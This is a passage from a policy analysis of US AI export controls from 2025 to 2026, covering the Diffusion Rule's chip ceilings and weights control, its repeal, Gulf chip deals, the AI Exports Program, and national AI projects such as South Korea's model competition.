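| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
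| Approved national operator, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Because these are limits on performance, a chip twice as fast as an H100 would use them up twice as quickly.

The country ceiling of 790 million limited the total that could be installed under ordinary licences over three years. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. The bureau would presume approval until a country reached its ceiling and refuse applications after that. Each applicant had to show a purchase order, and a licence normally lasted a year, which would have made it harder to reserve a country's allowance without buying anything. But the allowance went to whoever applied first. If one Indian conglomerate had ordered 50,000 H100s in February 2025, other Indian buyers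 would have needed another route until the government raised the ceiling or set a new one.

A government could get up to double its chip limit by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule included a list of countries that had done so, but the list was empty when the rule was published.

Small orders needed no licence. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed each buyer chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, shipped directly and not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it had not already used up the allowance. The bureau also wanted advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million or more, which is about 200 H100s. A conglomerate could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, because the "buyer" was the ultimate parent company. Small orders did not count towards the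 country ceiling, which covered only licensed chips. The Nairobi hospital in the earlier example could have bought its single server without a licence.

A separate exception covered private companies that made or stored chips and servers for onward sale, so factories in the middle countries could keep handling far more chips than those countries could install.

### Approved data-centre operators

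Anyone who wanted a very large data centre in a middle-tier country would normally have sought approval as a universal or national "validated end user".

Universal status was open to companies based in the United States or a partner country. One approval let a company build data centres anywhere except the embargoed countries. The company could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

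An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in middle countries, including at most 70,000 in India, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. Those 70,000 would have been more than India's whole ceiling for ordinary licences, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that approved operators' chips did not count against the host country's ceiling.

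Companies based anywhere outside the embargoed countries could apply for national status, and each approval covered one country. Several operators could work in the same country, each with its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027, as the table shows. The bureau set these limits to keep a national operator about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster the bureau expected the most advanced models to need.

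Both kinds of operator had to meet strict conditions. AGORA's text required security in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and a yearly outside audit. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator had to report its chips twice a year and show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. A national operator also had to list its current and potential customers and explain how it would prove that its chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers.

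National status also depended on diplomacy. Under the guidelines, an operator was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and it could lose that status if either government ended the arrangement. A company that invested billions of dollars in such a data centre would have been relying on good relations between the two governments for as long as it needed new chips.

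### The control on closed weights

The rule added entry 4E091 to the US export-control list, covering the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about 2.6 times the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The Bureau of Industry and Security used compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It saw no point in controlling models trained with less compute because they were already stored around the world.

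The count included fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and in some cases a teacher model's compute. If more than a tenth of a new model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a model, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model that took 10²⁶ to train. The total is at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the new model falls under the control. The European Commission later took the opposite approach, leaving out the parent model's compute. The US provision was difficult to apply to outsiders distilling a rival's model, because they would seldom know the figure to add.

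Published weights were exempt, whatever the compute behind them. No open-weight model was known to have passed 10²⁶ at the time, and the bureau judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". It gave safety research by small groups and translation tools built by small companies as examples of those benefits. A closed model derived from a published one was also exempt unless the developer had added a lot of training. The list entry set the margin at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. (The bureau's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.)

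That benchmark figure depended on the best open-weight model. A closed model was exempt from control if its training took fewer operations than it would take, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained on less than that could leave the country without a licence, and the margin for modifying an open-weight model would rise to 7.5 × 10²⁵. Later gains in training efficiency would not lower the threshold again.

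The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than a free one. The free model could come from any publisher, so if the rule had been in force in July 2026, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 could have loosened a US control on American companies.

The control also covered the weights of closed models above the threshold that were produced abroad on advanced chips subject to US export law. Almost all developers outside China were using such chips, or planned to. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on NVIDIA hardware would have needed an American licence to transfer the weights to an Indian partner. Further training on other hardware did not remove this requirement.

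The bureau would presume refusal of licence applications for recipients based outside the partner countries. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could receive the weights without a licence, and could store them in a middle country if the facility met the security rules. The weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one for asking the model questions.

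A thief with a network connection could copy a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3's, in six months at about 100 kilobytes a second. Almost any ordinary connection is faster than that, so in effect the rule required narrow interfaces everywhere.

The bureau also warned cloud companies that it would regard helping to train a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a company based outside the partner countries as a "red flag", a sign that an illegal export might follow. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad, then apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. If the weights left without a licence, the provider might have aided the violation. The warning went further than the reporting duty in the stalled cloud proposal of January 2024, but it did not ban renting chips to foreigners.

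### What developers in India, Germany and China could do

Consider a developer based in each country that wants to train a large model, keep the weights and sell access to it.

The Indian developer could buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. With a licence it could draw on India's allowance of about 50,000, and with national operator status it could have 100,000 by the end of 2025. It could train any model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If chips reach half their peak speed, as assumed earlier, 1,700 H100s would take nearly four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. All 50,000 in a single cluster would take about seven weeks.

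The country ceiling would therefore not have kept India below the weights threshold. The bureau relied on conditions of use instead. An approved operator could not train a model above the threshold in a middle country without permission, even if it had the chips. For a developer with ordinary licensed chips, the weights control applied to moving the weights, not to training, though the bureau could attach conditions to a licence. Such a developer could apparently train the model and keep the weights on its own servers. It could serve the model to customers or publish it, but it needed US permission to give the closed weights to another Indian company.

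The Indian developer could download any open American model and use any hosted one whose provider accepted it as a customer. It would almost certainly not have received a closed frontier model's weights, but an American company could store them in its own secure data centre in Mumbai and serve Indian customers from there.

The German developer faced no ceiling on chip purchases. It had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies based outside the partner countries, or rent them to such companies for training models above the threshold. The bureau received a copy of the certification only if the developer's purchases reached a total score of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. The developer could train a model of any size in Germany, receive closed weights from American companies, and store its own weights in a secure facility in India. If it wanted a large data centre there,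 it could apply for universal status and accept the 7 per cent limit, but could use that data centre only for serving and smaller training runs.

A Chinese developer could not expect a licence for advanced data-centre chips or for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, even through a subsidiary abroad. It could still train on Chinese chips, on NVIDIA chips it already owned, and, for models below that threshold, on rented foreign machines. Any closed model it trained above the threshold on American chips would formally have come under US export law, though the US government would have struggled to enforce this inside China. The law would no longer have applied if the developer published the weights. The developer could also download any American open model. The rule put no new limit on access to hosted models, but OpenAI had already chosen to block customers in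 mainland China.

The rule restricted training most and use least. Frontier training would stay in the United States and 18 partner countries, while companies could serve frontier models from most of the world, mainly from data centres that American or allied firms controlled.

### "Responsible diffusion"

The government presented the rule as a way to spread AI as well as to contain it. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it took account of "the desire of our allies to share in the benefits of this technology". In the rule's introduction, the bureau argued that foreign companies would find good uses for AI that American firms would miss, and mentioned tutoring, drug development and climate modelling. It also argued that a staged release gives governments time to study each generation of models and prepare safeguards before the weights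 spread.

The claim holds up fairly well for ordinary users, but the rule restricted or ignored the other three senses of democratisation, which concern development, profits and governance. It put no new restrictions on applications or programming interfaces, and approved operators could run models for customers in the middle countries. Its limits on development were explicitly meant to keep those countries' own operators about a year behind. Profits would probably have followed the data centres and gone largely to American and allied companies. The governments of the middle countries could negotiate over their own treatment but had no part in setting the thresholds.

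The case for accepting that trade-off rests on the difference between using a model and possessing its weights. A provider can close the account of a company that abuses a hosted model, but it cannot take back weights that a government has stolen. If the next generation of models made it much easier to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, as the bureau expected, a year's delay would be worth a lot. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, who broadly defended the approach, stressed that American chips gave Washington leverage over security standards abroad. Foreign operators wanted the chips badly enough to accept guards, audits and inspections that they would otherwise have refused.

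That leverage depended on buyers having no other supplier, and NVIDIA and other opponents focused their criticism there. They argued that countries facing a ceiling would turn to Chinese suppliers, and that American companies would lose sales and the influence that came with them. Defenders replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export, partly because of American controls on chipmaking equipment. This was a good answer for 2025 but a weaker one for a lasting policy, because a ceiling gives buyers a reason to help a second supplier grow. The three-year timetable limited this risk somewhat, since the bureau planned to review the figures every year.

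NVIDIA's commercial interest was obvious, and the rule left its biggest customers, the American cloud companies, plenty of room to buy. But those companies had their own objections. Microsoft wanted the new administration to lift the quantity limits on the middle countries while keeping security standards for data centres there. The percentage limits tied a company's growth abroad to its growth at home, regardless of foreign demand, and were harder on small firms than on large ones. Under universal status, a cloud company with 100,000 H100s could place only 7,000 in India, while a company with a million could place 70,000. The smaller company could have applied for national status instead, with a limit of 100,000 by the end of 2025, but only if the Indian and American governments had reached an arrangement.

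Opponents also complained of bureaucracy. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to bring in only 800 additional submissions. That estimate looks low for a worldwide licensing system with certificates, notices, audits and half-yearly chip counts, although companies would have done most of the work.

The middle countries had the strongest grievance. The European Commission immediately protested against the restrictions on some of its member states. A Polish company would have faced limits that its German competitor did not, even though both operate in the EU's single market, and opening an office in Berlin would not have removed those limits. The uniform ceiling was also hard to defend, since India and Iceland each got 790 million although India has more than three thousand times as many people.

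The US government could reply that the ceiling was only a default. A country could double it by giving assurances, its companies could apply for national status, and small orders did not count towards it. India could have had several hundred thousand H100s by 2027 if a few operators had qualified. But all of these routes needed American approval, and Washington could withdraw operator status later. A government that wanted AI under its own law would still have depended on the United States, even with higher limits, because Washington would have set them.

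Other critics thought the weights control did too little. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic, since open models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen all escaped it. None of those models was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations when the rule came out, so the control would not have covered them even without the exemption. The control was aimed at the theft and unsafe storage of closed models, and exempting open models does not make closed ones less secure. The criticism does apply in the longer term, because once open models came close to the best closed ones, the moving threshold would release most closed weights from control and the rule would depend almost entirely on its chip limits.

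The Bureau of Industry and Security's request for comments received 67 responses before it closed in May 2025. By then the new administration was handling the dispute over the ceilings, and it had its own reasons for wanting American chips in more countries.

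## 2025: the rule is dropped and American AI exports become the goal

On 20 January 2025, a week after the Diffusion Rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that let anyone use it commercially. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, on tests of mathematics and programming. NVIDIA's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January as investors wondered whether frontier AI needed so many chips. Policymakers in Washington were also asking whether limits on those chips still achieved anything.

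### Two readings of DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek first pre-trained a general model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It then turned V3 into R1, largely by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. The company later said that this stage used 512 H800s and cost under $300,000.

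Those who thought containment had failed pointed to these numbers. A company under US chip controls had nearly caught up using a fairly small cluster, and had then given the model away. The new American control on weights could not have prevented this, since DeepSeek trained the model in China, published it, and used about a thirtieth of the control's compute threshold. In April 2026, an expert comment from Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), still argued that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI.

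Defenders of chip limits drew on the same facts. NVIDIA could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so R1 was better evidence of the loophole in the first controls than of a failure of the later ones. DeepSeek's own report states that the $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3's efficiency fitted a trend that American laboratories were following too, and that whoever had more chips would get stronger models out of the same techniques. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which gave Amodei a reason to play up the embargo. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had no such reason, and he had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

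The two camps were partly judging the controls by different aims. R1 showed that the controls had failed to keep Chinese companies from building any model near the frontier, but it was much weaker evidence on whether they limited how many such models China could train and how many people it could serve. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped selling API credit for nearly three weeks because it was short of servers. Open weights got around part of that shortage, though, because companies elsewhere could serve R1 on their own chips.

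R1 also changed the argument about customers. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites a RAND study in which China's share of the global market for language models rose from about 3 to 13 per cent after R1's launch. The gains were largest in developing countries and countries with closer ties to China. Many of these countries were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

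The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Its reasons, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), were the burden on companies, the offence to countries placed in a "second tier", and harm to American innovation. National Law Review reports that chipmakers had led the campaign against the rule, joined by companies with data-centre projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still supported the rule's purpose, calling it "an important step forward", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*.

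On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips, the main alternative to NVIDIA's. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that the bureau presumed the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were made in violation of US export law, so a company that bought or used them without checking risked breaking that law itself. The administration wanted to remove the caps on American chips abroad while making Chinese ones legally risky.

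The department said in one version of the announcement that it had "announced" a rescission of the rule, and in another that it had "initiated" one. It later confirmed that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. Despite the promise not to enforce the rule, Chinese-owned buyers still needed licences, as guidance confirmed in May 2026.

The bureau sent a final rule on the subject to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren. The decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally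 in effect. It also found that the department's blanket promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

Exporters could ignore the rule in practice, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised them to keep checking their transactions against it because the government has five years to bring an export-control case. In principle, a later administration could have pursued a sale that this one had tolerated.

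The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect immediately and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes entry 4E091, the control on closed model weights, along with several licence exceptions. It keeps the exception for companies that make or store chips for onward sale, and the worldwide reach of US law over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

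As of December 2026, the Diffusion Rule's country ceilings and its weights control are no longer law. The Indian developer from the earlier example can buy chips without a national quota and can give its closed weights to another Indian company without US approval. The Polish company no longer faces limits that did not apply to its German competitor. Exporters still need licences for China and other restricted destinations, and the November rule added new requirements for five countries and for some rented computing. The US government can still act against particular models by other means, as it did in June 2026.

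### Chip agreements with the Gulf states

The administration replaced the published ceilings with negotiation. President Trump was touring the Gulf in the week of the May 2025 announcement, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the first to benefit. Both already needed licences for advanced chips under the 2023 controls, because US officials feared the chips would reach China. Washington could therefore offer licences in the negotiations.

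Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of NVIDIA's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Approvals came more slowly, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. In July 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes as enhancing the UAE's favourable treatment.

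Qatar followed on 23 November 2026. Under the agreement announced in U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, may receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers, and the bureau will monitor compliance. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in US government documents.)

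This looks much like the system of approved operators that the administration had dropped. Under that system, a Qatari operator could have had the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. QAI's 100,000 chips may provide more or less computing power than that, depending on the chip model, since a newer chip can match several H100s.

The larger change is in how a country gets its allowance. The Diffusion Rule gave every middle country the same crude but public default, while a bilateral agreement depends on what each government can offer. The Commerce Department presents Qatar's chips as a follow-up to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States. Kenya could not offer anything comparable. US law does not currently require a licence for ordinary chip sales to Kenya, but if that changed, Kenya would negotiate from a weak position.

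QAI's allowance is enough to train models as well as serve them. If its 100,000 chips were no faster than H100s, ran at half their peak speed and worked as one cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks. That was the threshold above which the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. QAI could now train such a model and keep the weights, if it could find the engineers and data.

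### Open weights and full packages

The White House set out its broader policy in the AI Action Plan in July 2025. In 2024 NTIA had advised watching open-weight models without restricting them. The plan went further and recommended encouraging them, on the grounds that they help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and that American open models could become worldwide standards. It proposed to do this mostly by giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing and by helping small businesses adopt open models. Developers would still decide whether to release their models, so the plan did not guarantee that any American company would publish a frontier model.

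The plan also called for exporting hardware, models, software, applications and standards together "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the same day, directing the Commerce Department to organise these exports through the American AI Exports Program. The department asked for public comments in October 2025 and accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

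A proposal comes from a consortium, a group of companies that together offer every layer of an AI system. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, lists the layers as hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications. The first round was for "pre-set" consortia, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Technology Export Proposals Being Accepted* describes as standing teams that need not name a foreign buyer when they apply. The Commerce Secretary evaluates the proposals after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

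If the department designates a package, American commercial diplomats add it to a menu that they show to foreign governments and companies. When a buyer chooses the package, the consortium gets priority in government-to-government talks, priority referrals for federal financing and faster export-control reviews, but it must still obtain any export licence it needs.

*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the department had received 78 applications by mid-July, three times as many as it expected. Officials also worried that they had too few staff to do the selling. On 16 November the department designated the first 33 consortia. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that 19 companies anchor them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. By late 2026 the government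 had thus approved a catalogue of consortia rather than 33 exports. Applications opened on 30 November for a second phase, in which companies can seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

### Who controls an exported package

Salesforce's package, for example, runs AI agents on Hyperforce, the company's cloud system, using Salesforce's own xGen models and other companies' models. If Kenya's health ministry bought it for the Nairobi hospital, staff could use the agents and adapt them to local forms and procedures within the options Salesforce offers. Salesforce and its suppliers would train the models, and Salesforce would run the service.

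As with any hosted service, the provider or the US government could cut off the hospital's access, and here a model supplier could also withdraw its model. Kenya would have no weights to fall back on. Buying every layer from one consortium increases the risk, because a dispute over one layer can put the others at risk, and the hospital's staff would have had little practice running any of them.

A package that put an open-weight model on servers in Nairobi would leave the buyer with more than one that provided a hosted model. Either kind meets the requirements, since a package must include a model but the model can be hosted. Qatar's agreement contains both arrangements. QAI will hold a third of the chips itself, and an American operator will decide, under American law, whom to serve with the other two-thirds.

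In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, advised the US Department of Commerce to use the programme to advance an alternative to AI sovereignty, based on openness and competition. A country would rely on a choice of suppliers instead of trying to own its AI system. That is a reasonable offer for a country that could never afford its own system, provided it can still change suppliers after signing a contract.

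### Whether market share brings influence

Supporters of the programme expect it to bring strategic benefits as well as sales. William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary responsible, said in an International Trade Administration press release (2026) that it would help put global AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". In its public comment, *American AI Exports Program* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, saw a chance to "cement" the American lead over China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, described winning the AI race as having most of the world run on American technology. The term "diffusion", used in January 2025 for a system of limits, had come to mean market share.

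Market share is ambiguous because each layer of the AI stack, such as chips or models, has its own. A Kenyan company that serves Kimi K3 on NVIDIA servers adds to the American share of chips and to the Chinese share of models.

Masoud, a student fellow at Georgetown's law school, makes the case for influence at more length and sets out the assumptions behind American AI strategy. These concern whether AI will advance through sudden breakthroughs or gradual improvement, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China mainly wants to reach the frontier first or also wants to export infrastructure and its approach to regulating data. Masoud argues that diffusion matters whichever assumptions are right. If copying is easy, the advantage goes to whoever uses AI best, and if chips remain scarce, it goes to whoever controls access to them.

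Masoud concludes from this that Washington should offer its partners shared computing, training and development loans, while keeping strict controls on military uses by adversaries. Countries that cannot get American systems will buy others. Helping them would build "dependence of the healthy kind", meaning on common standards, interoperability and trusted supply.

The argument also depends heavily on adoption lasting, and the evidence suggests that adoption of models does not. If one release could quadruple China's market share, another could reverse the gain, and an American lead won through popular chatbots would be no safer. Adoption is more likely to last for data centres, cloud contracts and tax systems, which take years to replace.

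Masoud's historical support is also incomplete. It relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that electricity and computing gave the most power to the countries that spread them most widely through their own economies. That is a good reason to get AI into American factories and hospitals, but it does not show that selling AI to Kenyan hospitals gives Washington influence over Kenya.

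Even if exports bring influence, the programme may not add many. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft and warn against merely approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Large cloud companies were selling abroad long before the programme listed them. It would add exports only through sales that needed its financing or diplomacy, probably in poorer countries, and the designations made so far cannot show whether such sales have happened.

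Critics object that this is still dependence, described more kindly. The United States has leverage only if it can withhold something the customer cannot easily replace. Masoud's "healthy" version would soften the dependence, because interoperable systems let a customer change supplier, and Masoud also wants export rules that survive a change of administration. But Washington has little leverage over a customer who can easily leave, so this version would bring less of the promised influence.

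Recent practice has been less stable than Masoud recommends. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department named the 33 consortia and filed the rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. A Brazilian company that had planned its own data centre learned that its American competitor in Brazil could get chips more easily. According to a summary in Just Security's *Export Controls*, the American move away from a rules-based system is leading India to hedge against relying heavily on American technology.

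"Democratize" in Masoud's title mostly means strengthening democracies by helping their governments deliver services, though the biggest chip agreements so far have gone to Gulf monarchies. This meaning differs from the four that Seger and colleagues described. Judged by those four, an export package mainly widens use. Development spreads only where the buyer gets its own weights or chips, most of the profit goes to the consortium, and foreign users have no say in what the models refuse or when the service might end.

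The policy can still be defended on reasonable grounds. Few countries can build a frontier model, and most of the others can realistically choose only a Chinese supplier, a weaker model or nothing. A second supplier improves their bargaining position even if both suppliers are self-interested. The Action Plan also supports open weights, which would leave these countries less dependent. But Washington cannot switch off an open American model running on Kenyan machines, so an administration that wants leverage has a reason to put more effort into selling packages.

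## 2025 and 2026: countries build or host AI under their own control

While the US government was putting together its AI export packages, many of the intended customers were spending public money on their own AI. South Korea, Switzerland and India trained national models, and the European Union paid for computing centres. American companies sold "sovereign" versions of their services to governments that wanted more control than a standard foreign service offered, without building their own. All of these arrangements leave a country dependent on foreigners for something, so it is useful to compare them by what that is.

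### What a country can control

Domestic control of AI is easiest to judge one layer at a time. The most important layers are energy and data centres, chips, training data, model weights, serving, and the law that binds whoever serves the model. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, concludes that almost no country can be self-sufficient in all of them, because a few suppliers dominate at too many points in the supply chain, from mining to finished applications.

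If a foreign supplier stops cooperating, a country can lose access to a hosted service the same day, but installed chips and downloaded models keep working for years, though they fall behind newer ones. Nobody can take back training data that the country has already copied. A government with limited money therefore has good reason to secure its ability to serve models first and leave chip design until much later.

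People who ask for sovereignty may want different things. Self-sufficiency means producing every layer at home. Assured access means having a promise from a foreign supplier, and preferably its government, to keep supplying. Control over operations means that the country's own people run the service under its own law and can keep it going through a dispute.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that most governments really want "AI agency", the ability to make choices that suit their own interests. It says they will probably combine assured access with a cheaper domestic fallback. Tanner and colleagues recommend a similar approach, "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies layer by layer, buys from several suppliers and insists on standards that let it switch between them.

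Countries can rely on assured access only if they trust the promise behind it. The workshop memo reports that many countries do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that foreign reaction to the June 2026 shutdown centred on an American "kill switch".

### South Korea's competition

South Korea launched its national model project in June 2025. The target was at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. According to Digital Today, the science ministry required each team to design and pre-train its model in Korea, so a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify.

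In January 2026 that rule eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the favourites. Asia Business Daily reports that Naver had used the vision encoder from a Chinese model, including the encoder's weights. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. SemiAnalysis traces this one to Alibaba's Qwen models, but notes in Naver's defence that such encoders are neural networks separate from the language model.

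SK Telecom, which survived, has published the most detail. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of which are active for each token. The company pre-trained it on about 8.2 trillion tokens and planned for roughly 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips. By the usual formula, pre-training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as DeepSeek's V3 used and about 4 per cent as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

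SK Telecom does not give a cost, but running 512 chips for 70 days takes about 860,000 chip-hours, or $3.4 million at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. Staff, data, experiments and the model's predecessor would add a good deal to that. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) budgeted about 75 days on 1,024 H200 chips for the predecessor. SemiAnalysis concludes from the Korean results that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people think.

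SK Telecom compared A.X K2 with six foreign open-weight models, using its own tests and scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. A.X K2 came first on several mathematics tests and one test of customer-service agents. It did much worse at other long tasks, scoring 36 per cent on a test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 66 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

The Korean-language results were closer than the programme's supporters might have hoped:

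| Korean-language test | A.X K2 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| CLIcK | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| KoBALT | 73.0 | 75.3 |

DeepSeek-V4 Flash is a Chinese model less than half the size of A.X K2, and anyone can download it. The comparison also leaves out Kimi K3 and every closed model, so it cannot show how close A.X K2 came to the 95 per cent target.

The "from scratch" rule allows plenty of foreign help. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on American chips, took its English web text mainly from a collection published by NVIDIA, and adopted a method from DeepSeek for handling long documents. Other developers' open models generated some of the training data, and a "strong external model" supplied reference answers for grading A.X K2's replies. None of this lets anyone abroad switch off A.X K2, but Alibaba could not have switched off Naver's copy of the encoder either. The rule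 tests whether Koreans can build a model themselves, which is a reasonable thing for a government to fund, but it gives little evidence of whether they can keep one running.

In the second evaluation, in August 2026, the ministry eliminated Motif 3, a model from the start-up Motif Technologies. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that it ranked tenth in the world on Artificial Analysis' general index and first among models from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 points out of 100, and experts and users awarded the rest. The full scores, reported by 최, 안 and 서 (2026) in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, put SK Telecom first with 70.6 and Motif last with 65.8. The ministry praised SK Telecom's large commercial deployments and the start-up Upstage's link with Daum, a Korean web portal. By this stage it was looking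 for a supplier that Koreans would use, which was not necessarily the one with the strongest model.

By then the original target was becoming unreachable. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a second project. Officials justified it by citing the leap in ability they saw in Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a venture that could compete with the leading Chinese open models, and private companies must match the money. The government is taking shares so that the public can share in any returns, a rare attempt to democratise profits. The project is meant to make Korea less dependent, but more than four-fifths of the public money, about 3.9 trillion won, would go to American hardware, in the form of 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Another 800 billion won is for training data.

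The first competition continues alongside the new project. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), two finalists are expected in February 2027 and the new project is expected to start in March. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that both projects are necessary, since companies and ministries will use whichever model is stronger. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state what the new project is for and to avoid paying twice for the same data. Money does not seem to be the main constraint, as *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports a plan to spend about $16 billion on AI, chips and data centres in 2027, on top of the 4.7 trillion won.

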